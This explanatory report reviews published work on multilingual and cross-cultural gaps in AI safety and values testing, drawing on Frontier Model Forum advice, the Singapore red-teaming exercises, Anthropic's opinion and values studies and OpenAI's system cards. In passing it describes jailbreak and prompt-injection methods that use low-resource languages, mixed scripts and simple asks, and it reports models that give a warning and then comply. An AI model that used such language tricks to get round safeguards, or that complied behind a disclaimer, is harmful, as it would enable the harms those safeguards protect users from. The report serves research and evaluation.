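# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published on cross-cultural gaps in their safety and values testing

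## What a cross-cultural gap in safety testing is, and what the companies say jointly

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release to learn whether they will help people do harm. Some companies also measure which opinions and values a model expresses. Most of these tests began in English and in the United States, but people all over the world now use the models. A cross-cultural gap is the difference between how well a test or safeguard works for the language and society its makers had in mind and how well it works elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each published work on such gaps, and in July 2026 an industry body that all three belong to publicly described them.

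### How companies test a model, and where English comes in

A model first learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, where some languages are far more common than others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that French, an official language in 27 countries, counts as well represented yet accounts for only 4.3% of pages in a recent edition of the web archive Common Crawl. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, as is the case for Farsi, which has more than 60 million native speakers.

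The company then trains the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Anthropic also trains its models to follow a constitution, a written statement of principles. English can influence this stage through the principles and the raters, who judge answers in the languages they read and by the manners they know.

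In a refusal test, a company sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A second list, of harmless requests, is used to check for over-refusal, which means declining requests that are harmless. Both lists usually follow a hazard taxonomy, the set of harm categories that the test covers. In red teaming, which is less scripted, people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave badly. OpenAI brings in outsiders for some of this work. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round the model's safety training. Companies may also place a safety classifier around the model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. To measure opinions, researchers put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with those of people in different countries, as Anthropic did with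 its dataset GlobalOpinionQA. A company usually publishes its results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

Another language model, known as a model-based grader or LLM judge, now frequently scores these answers, which often number in the many thousands. A single test can therefore rely on English in three ways: its developers write the prompts in English and have them translated, they base the hazard taxonomy on the laws and public arguments of their own country, and they use a grader that may read English better than any other language.

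### Three kinds of gap

A safeguard that works in one language can be weaker in another. At a 2026 contest organised by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected data out of a simulated app in English. In Khmer, the same app released the data immediately when simply asked whether it knew any special words, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

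A harm category can also fail to fit another society. One of Vij and colleagues' copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The copyright in Eliot's work expired in Canada on 1 January 2016. The annotator judged the Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that the prompt no longer tested anything because a model does no harm by reproducing the poem there.

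The remaining gap is in the values that a model's answers reflect, which refusal tests don't measure. A model may refuse every dangerous request in every language and still answer questions about family, religion or government much as people in a few countries would. If two populations disagree on a survey question about the duties of grown children, the model's answer will be closer to one population's view.

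### The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026

The nearest thing to a joint statement from the companies is the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, dated 7 July 2026. The Forum is a non-profit founded in 2023. Member firms fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to its *Our mission* page. Its *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six held board seats according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). No company signed the brief individually, so it binds none of them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all help to fund and govern the Forum.

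The brief distinguishes multilingual from multicultural weaknesses. A multilingual weakness is one where a change of language, dialect or script makes a safeguard less effective. An attacker might translate a forbidden request into a low-resource language, mix two languages in one prompt, or use an unusual script that the model can read but a filter misses. A multicultural weakness is one where a test or safeguard misjudges harm because local norms, laws or references differ. The Forum gives the example of a country without controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. The two can combine, so a model may pass a language test but fail when the same exchange depends on a local idiom or figure of authority.

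The Frontier Model Forum, which the developers fund, writes that "safety training rarely occurs in non-English languages" and that, where it does occur, it covers only a handful of languages with plenty of text. Most multilingual safety benchmarks (fixed test sets for comparing models) cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. The Forum does not know whether the failures outside English arise in the model itself, in the classifiers around the finished product, or in both, and it advises developers to test the two separately. It gives no figures from member companies, so readers cannot tell which developer trains for safety in which languages.

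In the brief, the Forum favours tests written from the start by speakers of the language, because translated English benchmarks read unnaturally, drift in meaning and can miss harms that have no English counterpart. It tells developers not to rely solely on graders that haven't been validated for the language being tested, or on one aggregate score. They should report results by language, harm category and method of attack, and by dialect or script where relevant, and show how far the raters disagreed. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests full coverage for a group of priority languages, basic coverage for more, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource ones. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any of them.

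All this advice concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced cyberattacks, the Forum's usual subjects. The brief notes that existing multilingual benchmarks mostly cover topics such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety, and acknowledges that more work is needed on how multicultural weaknesses bear on CBRN and cyber risks. It sets no standard for tests on religion, sexuality or political speech, where societies differ sharply over what is harmful, and does not address whose opinions a model expresses.

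The companies had made a broader promise a few months earlier, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced these on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Both commitments are voluntary. One is to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The other, in the Frontier Model Forum's summary, recognises the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the participants as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian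 developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

### What two Singapore-led exercises found

As evidence, the Forum cites two exercises that Singapore led. In the joint test that Vij and colleagues describe, Singapore's AI Safety Institute worked with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They drew 699 prompts from three existing sets, one of them part of Meta's Purple Llama security project. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Translators, helped by machine translation, turned them into more than 6,000 prompts in nine languages besides English. The partners tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, which anyone can download and run. A third model graded the answers, and people checked the grades and overruled the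 model where they disagreed.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers that were relevant and did not enable harm. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other (the institutes did not disclose which was which), and every language scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English, a modest gap. The gap was much wider on jailbreaks, where acceptability fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

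The national teams used different measures for their own languages, so the results do not form a ranking.

| Language | Safeguard result | Disagreement between grader and people |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into the input) succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model, compared with 26.3% in English; 33% and 23% against the other | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent; over 75% of one model's answers came back in English | 15.0% |
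| Mandarin | Acceptability of 65% and 67% for the two models on prompt injection | 10.6% |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection | 8.3% |
| Korean | Injection succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases, and only in English in 29 | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | The two models differed by up to 31 points | 5% or less |
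| Malay | Generally weaker than English; models often gave a warning and then complied | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No significant difference from English, on a smaller set without jailbreaks | 5% or less |

The disagreement column matters because a company that relies on a grader takes on its mistakes. In one Japanese set of 400 prompts, human annotators found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable. The grader flagged 41 of those, so its recall, the share of unsafe answers it flagged, was 51%. It flagged no safe answers, so its false positive rate (the share of safe answers wrongly flagged) was zero and its precision (the share of flagged answers that were unsafe) was 100%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one figure between 0 and 1, works out to 0.67. That score alone doesn't show that the grader missed about half of the unsafe answers. The grader did worse on the other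 model's answers, flagging 11 of 30 unsafe ones.

The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content, which the grader often accepted. In Kiswahili, the grader failed to recognise a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't". Translation also changed what some prompts requested. For example, an English prompt about forging handwriting became a prompt about copying handwriting in the Malay version.

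Vij and colleagues rightly call their findings indicative. They analysed a single run per language, most languages had few annotators, and the Japanese team reports that annotators could see the grader's verdict while forming their own. Neither of the models tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, and newer models replaced both long ago. The exercise is better evidence of the pitfalls of multilingual testing than of the safety of any current product.

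The other exercise, which IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in November and December 2024, did include models from Anthropic and Meta, but none from OpenAI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists the models as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Fifty-four specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in Singapore, and another 308 people from seven countries joined online. They looked for stereotypes by writing as ordinary users would, without knowing which model they were testing. Before the contest, experts from each country had chosen the biases that mattered most there. The Indian group added caste to the shared list and the South Korean group added physical appearance, two categories that a list drawn up elsewhere could easily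 lack.

In the in-person round, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions as real cases of bias, and 86.1% of those took only one prompt. Flattering questions worked particularly well, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes and English 30.6%. IMDA takes this split as a sign that guardrails are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' command of each language affected it. The percentages also cover only successful attempts, so they don't show how often attempts in each language succeeded.

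### Four questions for each company

A company's claim that its safeguards work across languages is hard to assess without answers to four questions, which are the same for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

1. Which languages and cultures did the company test? A list of languages is only half an answer, since a Cantonese speaker in Hong Kong and one in Canada live under different laws.
2. Did native speakers write the tests, or did the company translate them from English?
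3. Does the company give results for each language? An average can look close to English while jailbreaks succeed half the time in Korean.
4. What does the company say it changed as a result, whether in the training data, the hazard taxonomy, the classifier or the model?

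## Anthropic: whose opinions its models reflect, and how their values vary by language

Anthropic has published several studies of the values in its models' answers. Two directly address differences between countries and languages: the GlobalOpinionQA survey work of 2023 and a July 2026 study of how Claude answered real users in 20 languages. They measure different things, so their results can't be read as a single trend.

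### GlobalOpinionQA and its measure of similarity

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whose opinions a model's answers most resemble. The researchers built a dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should favour their own country's people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Pollsters had already put the questions to people in many countries, so the researchers could compare people's answers with those of the one Anthropic model they tested.

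A language model gives each possible answer a probability. For each question, Durmus and colleagues recorded those probabilities and set them beside the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of numbers, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. Similarity is 1 minus that distance, averaged over the questions:

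similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M))

Here P is the model's probabilities, Q is the country's shares, and M is their average. D(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all the options.

One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

| Step | USA | Russia |
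|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's and the country's figures for "a strong economy" | 21.3% | 42.2% |
| D for the model | 0.267 | 0.694 |
| D for the country | 0.145 | 0.512 |
| Mean of the two | 0.206 | 0.603 |
| Square root (the distance) | 0.454 | 0.776 |
| Similarity | 0.55 | 0.22 |

This calculation reduces the question to two options by counting every other reply as "a good democracy", although some respondents will have given no opinion. It also uses base-2 logarithms, which put the result between 0 and 1. Natural logarithms would give 0.62 and 0.35, with the countries in the same order.

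On this two-option reading, most Americans preferred democracy and so did the model, but the similarity is only 0.55 because the model was almost certain and Americans were split. A low score can therefore reflect a model's certainty rather than a difference of opinion. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF tend to spread their probability less evenly across the options.

### What happened when the researchers named a country or changed the language

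When given the survey questions as written, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues then tried two ways to shift its answers.

In one test, the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, and repeated this for six countries. On average, its answers became most similar to those of people in the country named. But that average can improve even when the model replaces a divided population with a stereotype, as it did when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model originally gave a 67.3% probability to "depends on the situation" and 0.8% to "morally unacceptable", while about 31% of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. Asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5%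 to "acceptable", although 42.1% of Russians chose "acceptable". Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

The other approach was to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model translated them, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. This didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people in countries that mainly speak these languages. Questions in Russian still drew answers more like those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than those of Russians. The two approaches could even produce opposite answers. On whether a government should be able to stop people calling for violent protests, the model predicted that a Turk would say yes, as 57% of Turkish respondents did. When the researchers asked the question in Turkish, it answered in favor of free speech.

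Durmus and colleagues think the likely cause is that most of the training text was English and the people who rated the model's answers were mainly North Americans working in English. The constitution included a few principles that encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the USA, but these appear to have been too weak to offset those influences. However, when they varied the amount of RLHF training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This suggests that the training text is a more likely cause than the raters, although the test varied the amount of feedback and not who gave it.

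The researchers acknowledge that national averages conceal disagreement within a country and that the surveys were not designed for language models. They also decline to say how closely a model should match any population, because they aimed to measure representation, not prescribe it. Anthropic has replaced the model many times since 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The dataset is still in use, including by one of the company's critics.

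### The 2026 study of real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, draws on a sample of 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample is split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from a two-week period in May 2026.

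An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's answers, and the researchers grouped these by hand into 339. A Claude model then read each conversation and marked each of the 339 as present or absent. The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, to find values that tend to appear together. Answers marked "warm" are often also marked "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". This produced four axes, each running between two groups of values.

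| Axis | Typical values at each end | Where Claude leaned furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth to rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigor in English and Russian |
| Depth to brevity | Nuance; compliance | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor to execution | Intellectual honesty; results | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

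Because people use Claude for different things in different languages, the researchers controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. Otherwise, Claude would seem warmer in a language simply because more of its users sought comfort. The differences that remained were largest on the warmth and candor axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to use polite language, make jokes and praise a person's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

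The four axes capture 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. According to The Decoder, that is 15% of the variation left after the controls. Language itself could explain a much smaller share. The axes leave out the other 85%, so two languages could look alike on all four and still differ in ways the study didn't capture. The largest average shift reported for any of the three models was 0.24 standard deviations, for Opus 4.7 towards caution. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations.

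The labelling is the weakest part of the design. According to The Decoder, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. If it mistook the ordinary courtesies of Hindi for warmth, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if the content of its answers were the same. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it doesn't rule out some remaining bias. The results also match what the company and users had already said about its models, such as that Sonnet 4.6 is warm, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the method measures something real. This is mild support at best, because the labeller comes from the same company and nobody had comparable impressions for the 20 languages.

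None of this shows whether Claude has moved closer to world opinion since 2023. Unlike GlobalOpinionQA, the 2026 study has no human answers to compare with, so a warmer manner in Arabic isn't evidence of whether Claude's views on religion or divorce resemble those of people in Egypt. The methods also differ, since the earlier work used multiple-choice questions and one model, while the later work used open conversation and three models. Language is also a poor proxy for country, especially in the case of English, which people use in many places with little else in common.

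Anthropic doesn't know which features of its training data cause the differences. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with more text, or the text in some languages may include a larger share of professional writing. The researchers write, "We also aren’t yet sure how much of this variation is desirable." Claude may be following a language's conversational norms, or it may be serving some speakers less well. The constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't say how they should vary by language, so there is no written standard for judging the Hindi result.

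### Refusals and the system cards

Tone and refusal are separate, and Anthropic reports its safeguard tests in its system cards. In the July study, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations in those cards have found differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests.

Even a small difference in refusal rates can matter. If a model refused 99.5% of harmful requests in English and 99% in Hindi, the gap would be half a percentage point, but twice as many harmful requests would succeed in Hindi. When a model refuses nearly every request in a test, the test can no longer separate strong languages from weak ones, which is one reason to use harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes new, harder safeguard assessments.

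A narrow gap in refusal rates across a few widely spoken languages would be evidence that refusal training carries over to those languages for direct requests. It would not show that the training works in Khmer or Kiswahili, or against an attacker who mixes languages or keeps rephrasing. Testers also need to measure over-refusal in each language, because a model can score well on harmful requests in Hindi by refusing harmless ones too.

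Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable adds strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. If Fable does well on a refusal test in some language, the cause could be the model or the added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test the safeguards separately from the model.

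### An outside critique of the constitution

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most direct challenge to Anthropic's approach. It argues that a constitution may entrench a cultural bias when its writers share the tradition that dominates the training text. Pourdavood selected the 55 World Values Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. He also rewrote every question as a request for advice. For example, the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose son had just come out as gay.

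Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The USA came 14th at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last at 0.29 and 0.28. Claude's profile is therefore closer to that of liberal northern Europe than to that of the USA. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02.

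Pourdavood compares one respondent with national averages, so his description of such positions as beyond all human populations makes them sound stranger than they are. A country can average 9.02 on a ten-point scale only if some of its people answer 10, and each of those people would also be "beyond" every country. Claude is unusual in how consistently it takes the end of the scale on tolerance, gender and democracy. It gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions.

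For the advice requests, Pourdavood added a line saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. The line did not change the position implied by Claude's advice in 75% of the 545 comparisons for which he had survey data. It moved the position towards the named country's views in 83 comparisons and away from them in 55. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of its answers. On gender and family, it gave a clear recommendation 80% of the time.

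Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from an adviser. A universalist would be glad that a gay teenager's father gets the same advice in Dhaka as in Stockholm. A pluralist would say that the law and the family's likely reaction are different in Dhaka, and that good advice has to account for both, which it can do without endorsing them. Pourdavood's coding measures the position behind the advice, so it doesn't show how well Claude handled the practical risks.

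His evidence that Claude has a stable profile is good. Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent raised refusals from 14.9% to 44.4%, but Claude gave nearly identical answers to the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced much the same profile. The evidence that the constitution is responsible is much weaker, because he had no version of Claude trained without one. He argues that a principle such as choosing the least discriminatory response pushes a model to the end of a scale. That is plausible, but he grants that the training text and human feedback may also contribute.

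Another limit is that the questions were picked for disagreement, so they provide little evidence about the many on which countries agree. Claude Sonnet 4 itself judged the advice without seeing the user's message, although a human coder who checked 40 answers agreed with it closely. Both models date from 2025, before Anthropic published the version of the constitution in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), so the findings may not hold for Claude as it is now.

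Research on OpenAI's GPT models, which Pourdavood summarises, is another reason to doubt that the constitution is the main cause. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five versions, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, 10 World Values Survey questions and compared the answers with data from 112 countries. All five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These models never trained on Anthropic's constitution but lean the same way as Claude, so the constitution could at most explain why Claude leans further.

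Tao and colleagues also found that telling a model to answer as a person from a given country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. This is compatible with Pourdavood's result, because a model could predict Egyptian opinion quite well and still give an Egyptian the advice it gives everyone else. Tao and colleagues asked the models to play a role, much as Durmus and colleagues had asked how a Russian would answer, while Pourdavood only told Claude where the user lived and then asked for advice.

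### The four questions

Anthropic's testing of values is broad. The 2023 work compared a model's opinions with those of people in many countries, though it tried only three languages besides English. The 2026 study covers 20 languages, but Anthropic chose them by how much people use them on Claude.ai. This excluded languages seldom used there, which are often the ones with the least training text.

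The model itself produced the 2023 translations, and native speakers checked them. The 2026 study uses what users wrote instead of translated prompts, which makes it more natural than a translated test. But it observes ordinary use, so it can't show how Claude responds to a dangerous request that few people make.

Anthropic reports values by language and names the languages in which Claude leans furthest in each direction. It says least about changes made to address these differences. Durmus and colleagues suggested more multilingual training text, more varied raters and more inclusive principles in the constitution, but left testing these ideas to later work. Three years later, the July study still lists the causes of the differences as an open question and reports no change to training in response to them. Public input has not addressed the differences either. Pourdavood points to an experiment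 in which Huang and colleagues (2024) drew up a constitution from the views of about 1,000 people, all of them American.

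## OpenAI: outside testers, results by language and a benchmark of Indian culture

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a footnote, it said it had mostly designed, built and tested its safety measures in English and "with a US-centric point of view". Most of the training text was in English, as was most of the data OpenAI used to shape the model's behaviour. It had some evidence that the safeguards carried over to other languages but had not tested this robustly. It expected errors, such as labelling text as hateful when people in another culture would not consider it hateful.

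The footnote affects how to read one of the card's main safety results, that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI does not break that figure down by language, so it probably applies mainly to English.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. OpenAI acknowledged that this probably influenced which risks they saw and how they tested the model's politics and values. Some of them got GPT-4 to write text favouring autocratic governments in several languages. OpenAI said it needed more testing to learn whether the choice of language changed the output.

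OpenAI did test general knowledge in other languages. It translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, into languages as small as Welsh, which has about 600,000 speakers. Its later publications also mostly give results by language for knowledge but not for safety.

### The Red Teaming Network

In September 2023 OpenAI invited outside experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers for its models. It prioritized geographic diversity and looked for people fluent in more than one language. It did not require technical skill, and the 26 fields it listed included anthropology and linguistics as well as chemistry and cybersecurity.

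Members might work as few as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI chose who took part in each project, paid them and required a non-disclosure agreement. These terms would suit, for example, a linguist in Lagos with a full-time job. In a few hours she could find a bad answer in Yoruba, but she could not measure how often the model gives one, and the non-disclosure agreement may prevent her from publishing what she found.

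Applications to OpenAI's red teaming network closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI said it might reopen them. Neither the call for applicants nor the company's 2024 publications on red teaming break down the network's members by country or its findings by culture. A white paper still cited the network as a source of testers in November 2024, but that does not show whether the network is active today.

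### How a tester's finding becomes an automated test

That white paper, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), explains how the company runs a campaign. OpenAI's staff usually decide first which risks to examine, and then who should test for them, considering profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. They gave more weight to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias in pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3. They also choose whether to give testers an early version of the model, to see what it can do without safeguards, or a later one, to see how well the safeguards hold. Testers usually record each prompt and answer with a harm category and a risk rating.

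OpenAI then decides whether each finding breaks one of its policies. If no policy applies, it may write a new one or change how it wants the model to behave. It can also build an automated test from the testers' prompts. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts like theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or reworded the prompts that broke the rules.

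A tester who knows that a phrase is a slur in one region could therefore give OpenAI a permanent test for it. But staff must first accept that the finding is a policy matter, and the model must be able to write convincing variations in the slur's language and grade the answers. A Hausa test, for example, would be unreliable if GPT-4 wrote Hausa badly.

Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers partly for their knowledge of regional politics and cultural contexts. They admit six limits of such testing: findings go out of date, campaigns are expensive, harmful content can hurt testers, published attacks can help criminals, early access gives testers a commercial or research advantage, and judging better models takes more knowledge. They do not list gaps in language or culture, but they call for more work on gathering the public's views about how models should behave.

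### GPT-4o: 45 languages among the testers

OpenAI drew on a broader group for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on the model between March and June 2024. Their fields of expertise exactly match the Red Teaming Network's list, which suggests that OpenAI recruited them through the network.

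The card names the testers but not their countries. The 45 languages are those the testers speak, and they may not have tested in all of them, so a Hausa speaker may have worked entirely in English. OpenAI lists "multilingual observations" among the topics the testers covered but reports little of what they observed, apart from GPT-4o sometimes speaking other languages with a non-native accent.

OpenAI splits one safety result by language. It added a classifier that ends a conversation if GPT-4o's voice departs from the approved voices, for example by imitating the user. The classifier's precision was 96% in English and 95% in all other languages combined, with 100% recall in both cases. But OpenAI warns that its moderation may cause over-refusals outside English and disconnect more conversations than necessary. This problem barely shows in the one-point difference in precision, perhaps because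 combining the other languages can hide one in which the classifier does badly.

The card's most detailed language results are for five African languages. OpenAI worked with outside researchers to have two English tests translated: ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

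| Language | Science, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Science, GPT-4o | Truthfulness, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Truthfulness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 94.8 | 53.6 | 81.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 71.4 | 26.1 | 55.4 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 75.4 | 29.1 | 59.2 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 86.5 | 40.0 | 64.4 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 65.8 | 28.3 | 51.1 |

OpenAI's commentary does not always match these figures. OpenAI reports Amharic's rise from 6.1% to 71.4% as Hausa's. It also says the gap with English narrowed in every language on both tests. On truthfulness, however, the gap widened between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, from 13.6 to 17.0 points in Swahili and from 25.3 to 30.3 in Yoruba, because English improved faster. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 in all five languages.

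The researchers also worked with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba to write a new reading test in those languages, on which GPT-4o scored 44.2%, 59.4% and 60.5% respectively. Like the other two tests, it doesn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A model that understands Amharic better may recognise a dangerous request more often, but it can also give more useful help when it fails to refuse.

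### Safety results from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested GPT-5's answers to harmful requests with two sets of conversations. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that both sets cover multiple languages, but it reports the scores by harm category, not by language. A language model graded the answers. Such graders can miss unsafe answers in languages other than English, so results by language would be more useful if the grader were also checked in each language. OpenAI could probably publish these results without running new tests, although some languages may have too few conversations for a reliable figure.

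More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. OpenAI's summary of their work lists the topics but omits the number of countries and languages, which OpenAI did give for GPT-4o. Microsoft's red team noted "marked improvements across multiple languages" but gave no figures. The card's multilingual section again covers MMLU, this time in 13 languages, and OpenAI describes the results as generally on par with existing models.

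Part of a health test in the same card comes closer to measuring a multicultural weakness. It checks whether a model adjusts its advice to local conditions, such as common diseases and available care. At least two physicians validated each example. OpenAI found no remaining failures of this kind in GPT-5's thinking version. That is good evidence about medical advice, but little evidence about hate speech or political questions, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

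OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no multilingual section. OpenAI breaks down the scores on its main test of disallowed content by eight harm categories, but not by language. It also has the new model write a new final answer to past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often the model will break the rules. For harassment, the estimate is about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns.

Since these are real conversations, the method could produce results for any language with enough users. The overall rate cannot reveal a problem in a language with few users. Suppose a language accounted for 0.1% of turns and had ten times the usual rate of harassment. The total would rise from 8.6 to about 8.7 per 100,000. That is far too little to notice, since OpenAI puts the simulation's median error at a factor of 1.2.

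The main results on harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) include separate scores for users under 18 and for tasks in which the model takes actions, but not for individual languages.

### A safety classifier with a knowledge test

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published its *Technical Report* on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of safety classifiers that anyone can download. Developers write a policy, and the classifier decides whether content breaks it. This design could reduce multicultural weaknesses, because an Indonesian platform, for example, can supply its own definition of hate speech. It helps less with multilingual weaknesses, because the classifier still has to understand the language of the post.

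OpenAI reports how well the models classify content, but not by language. Its hardest test counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy supplied, and the larger model scored 46.3%. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the larger model's F1 score was 79.3%. The "Multilingual Performance" section covers a different task, a version of MMLU that professional translators put into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9%. It scored between 80.2% and 85.3% in twelve languages, but 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The smaller model scored 63.5% in Swahili and 52.6% in Yoruba.

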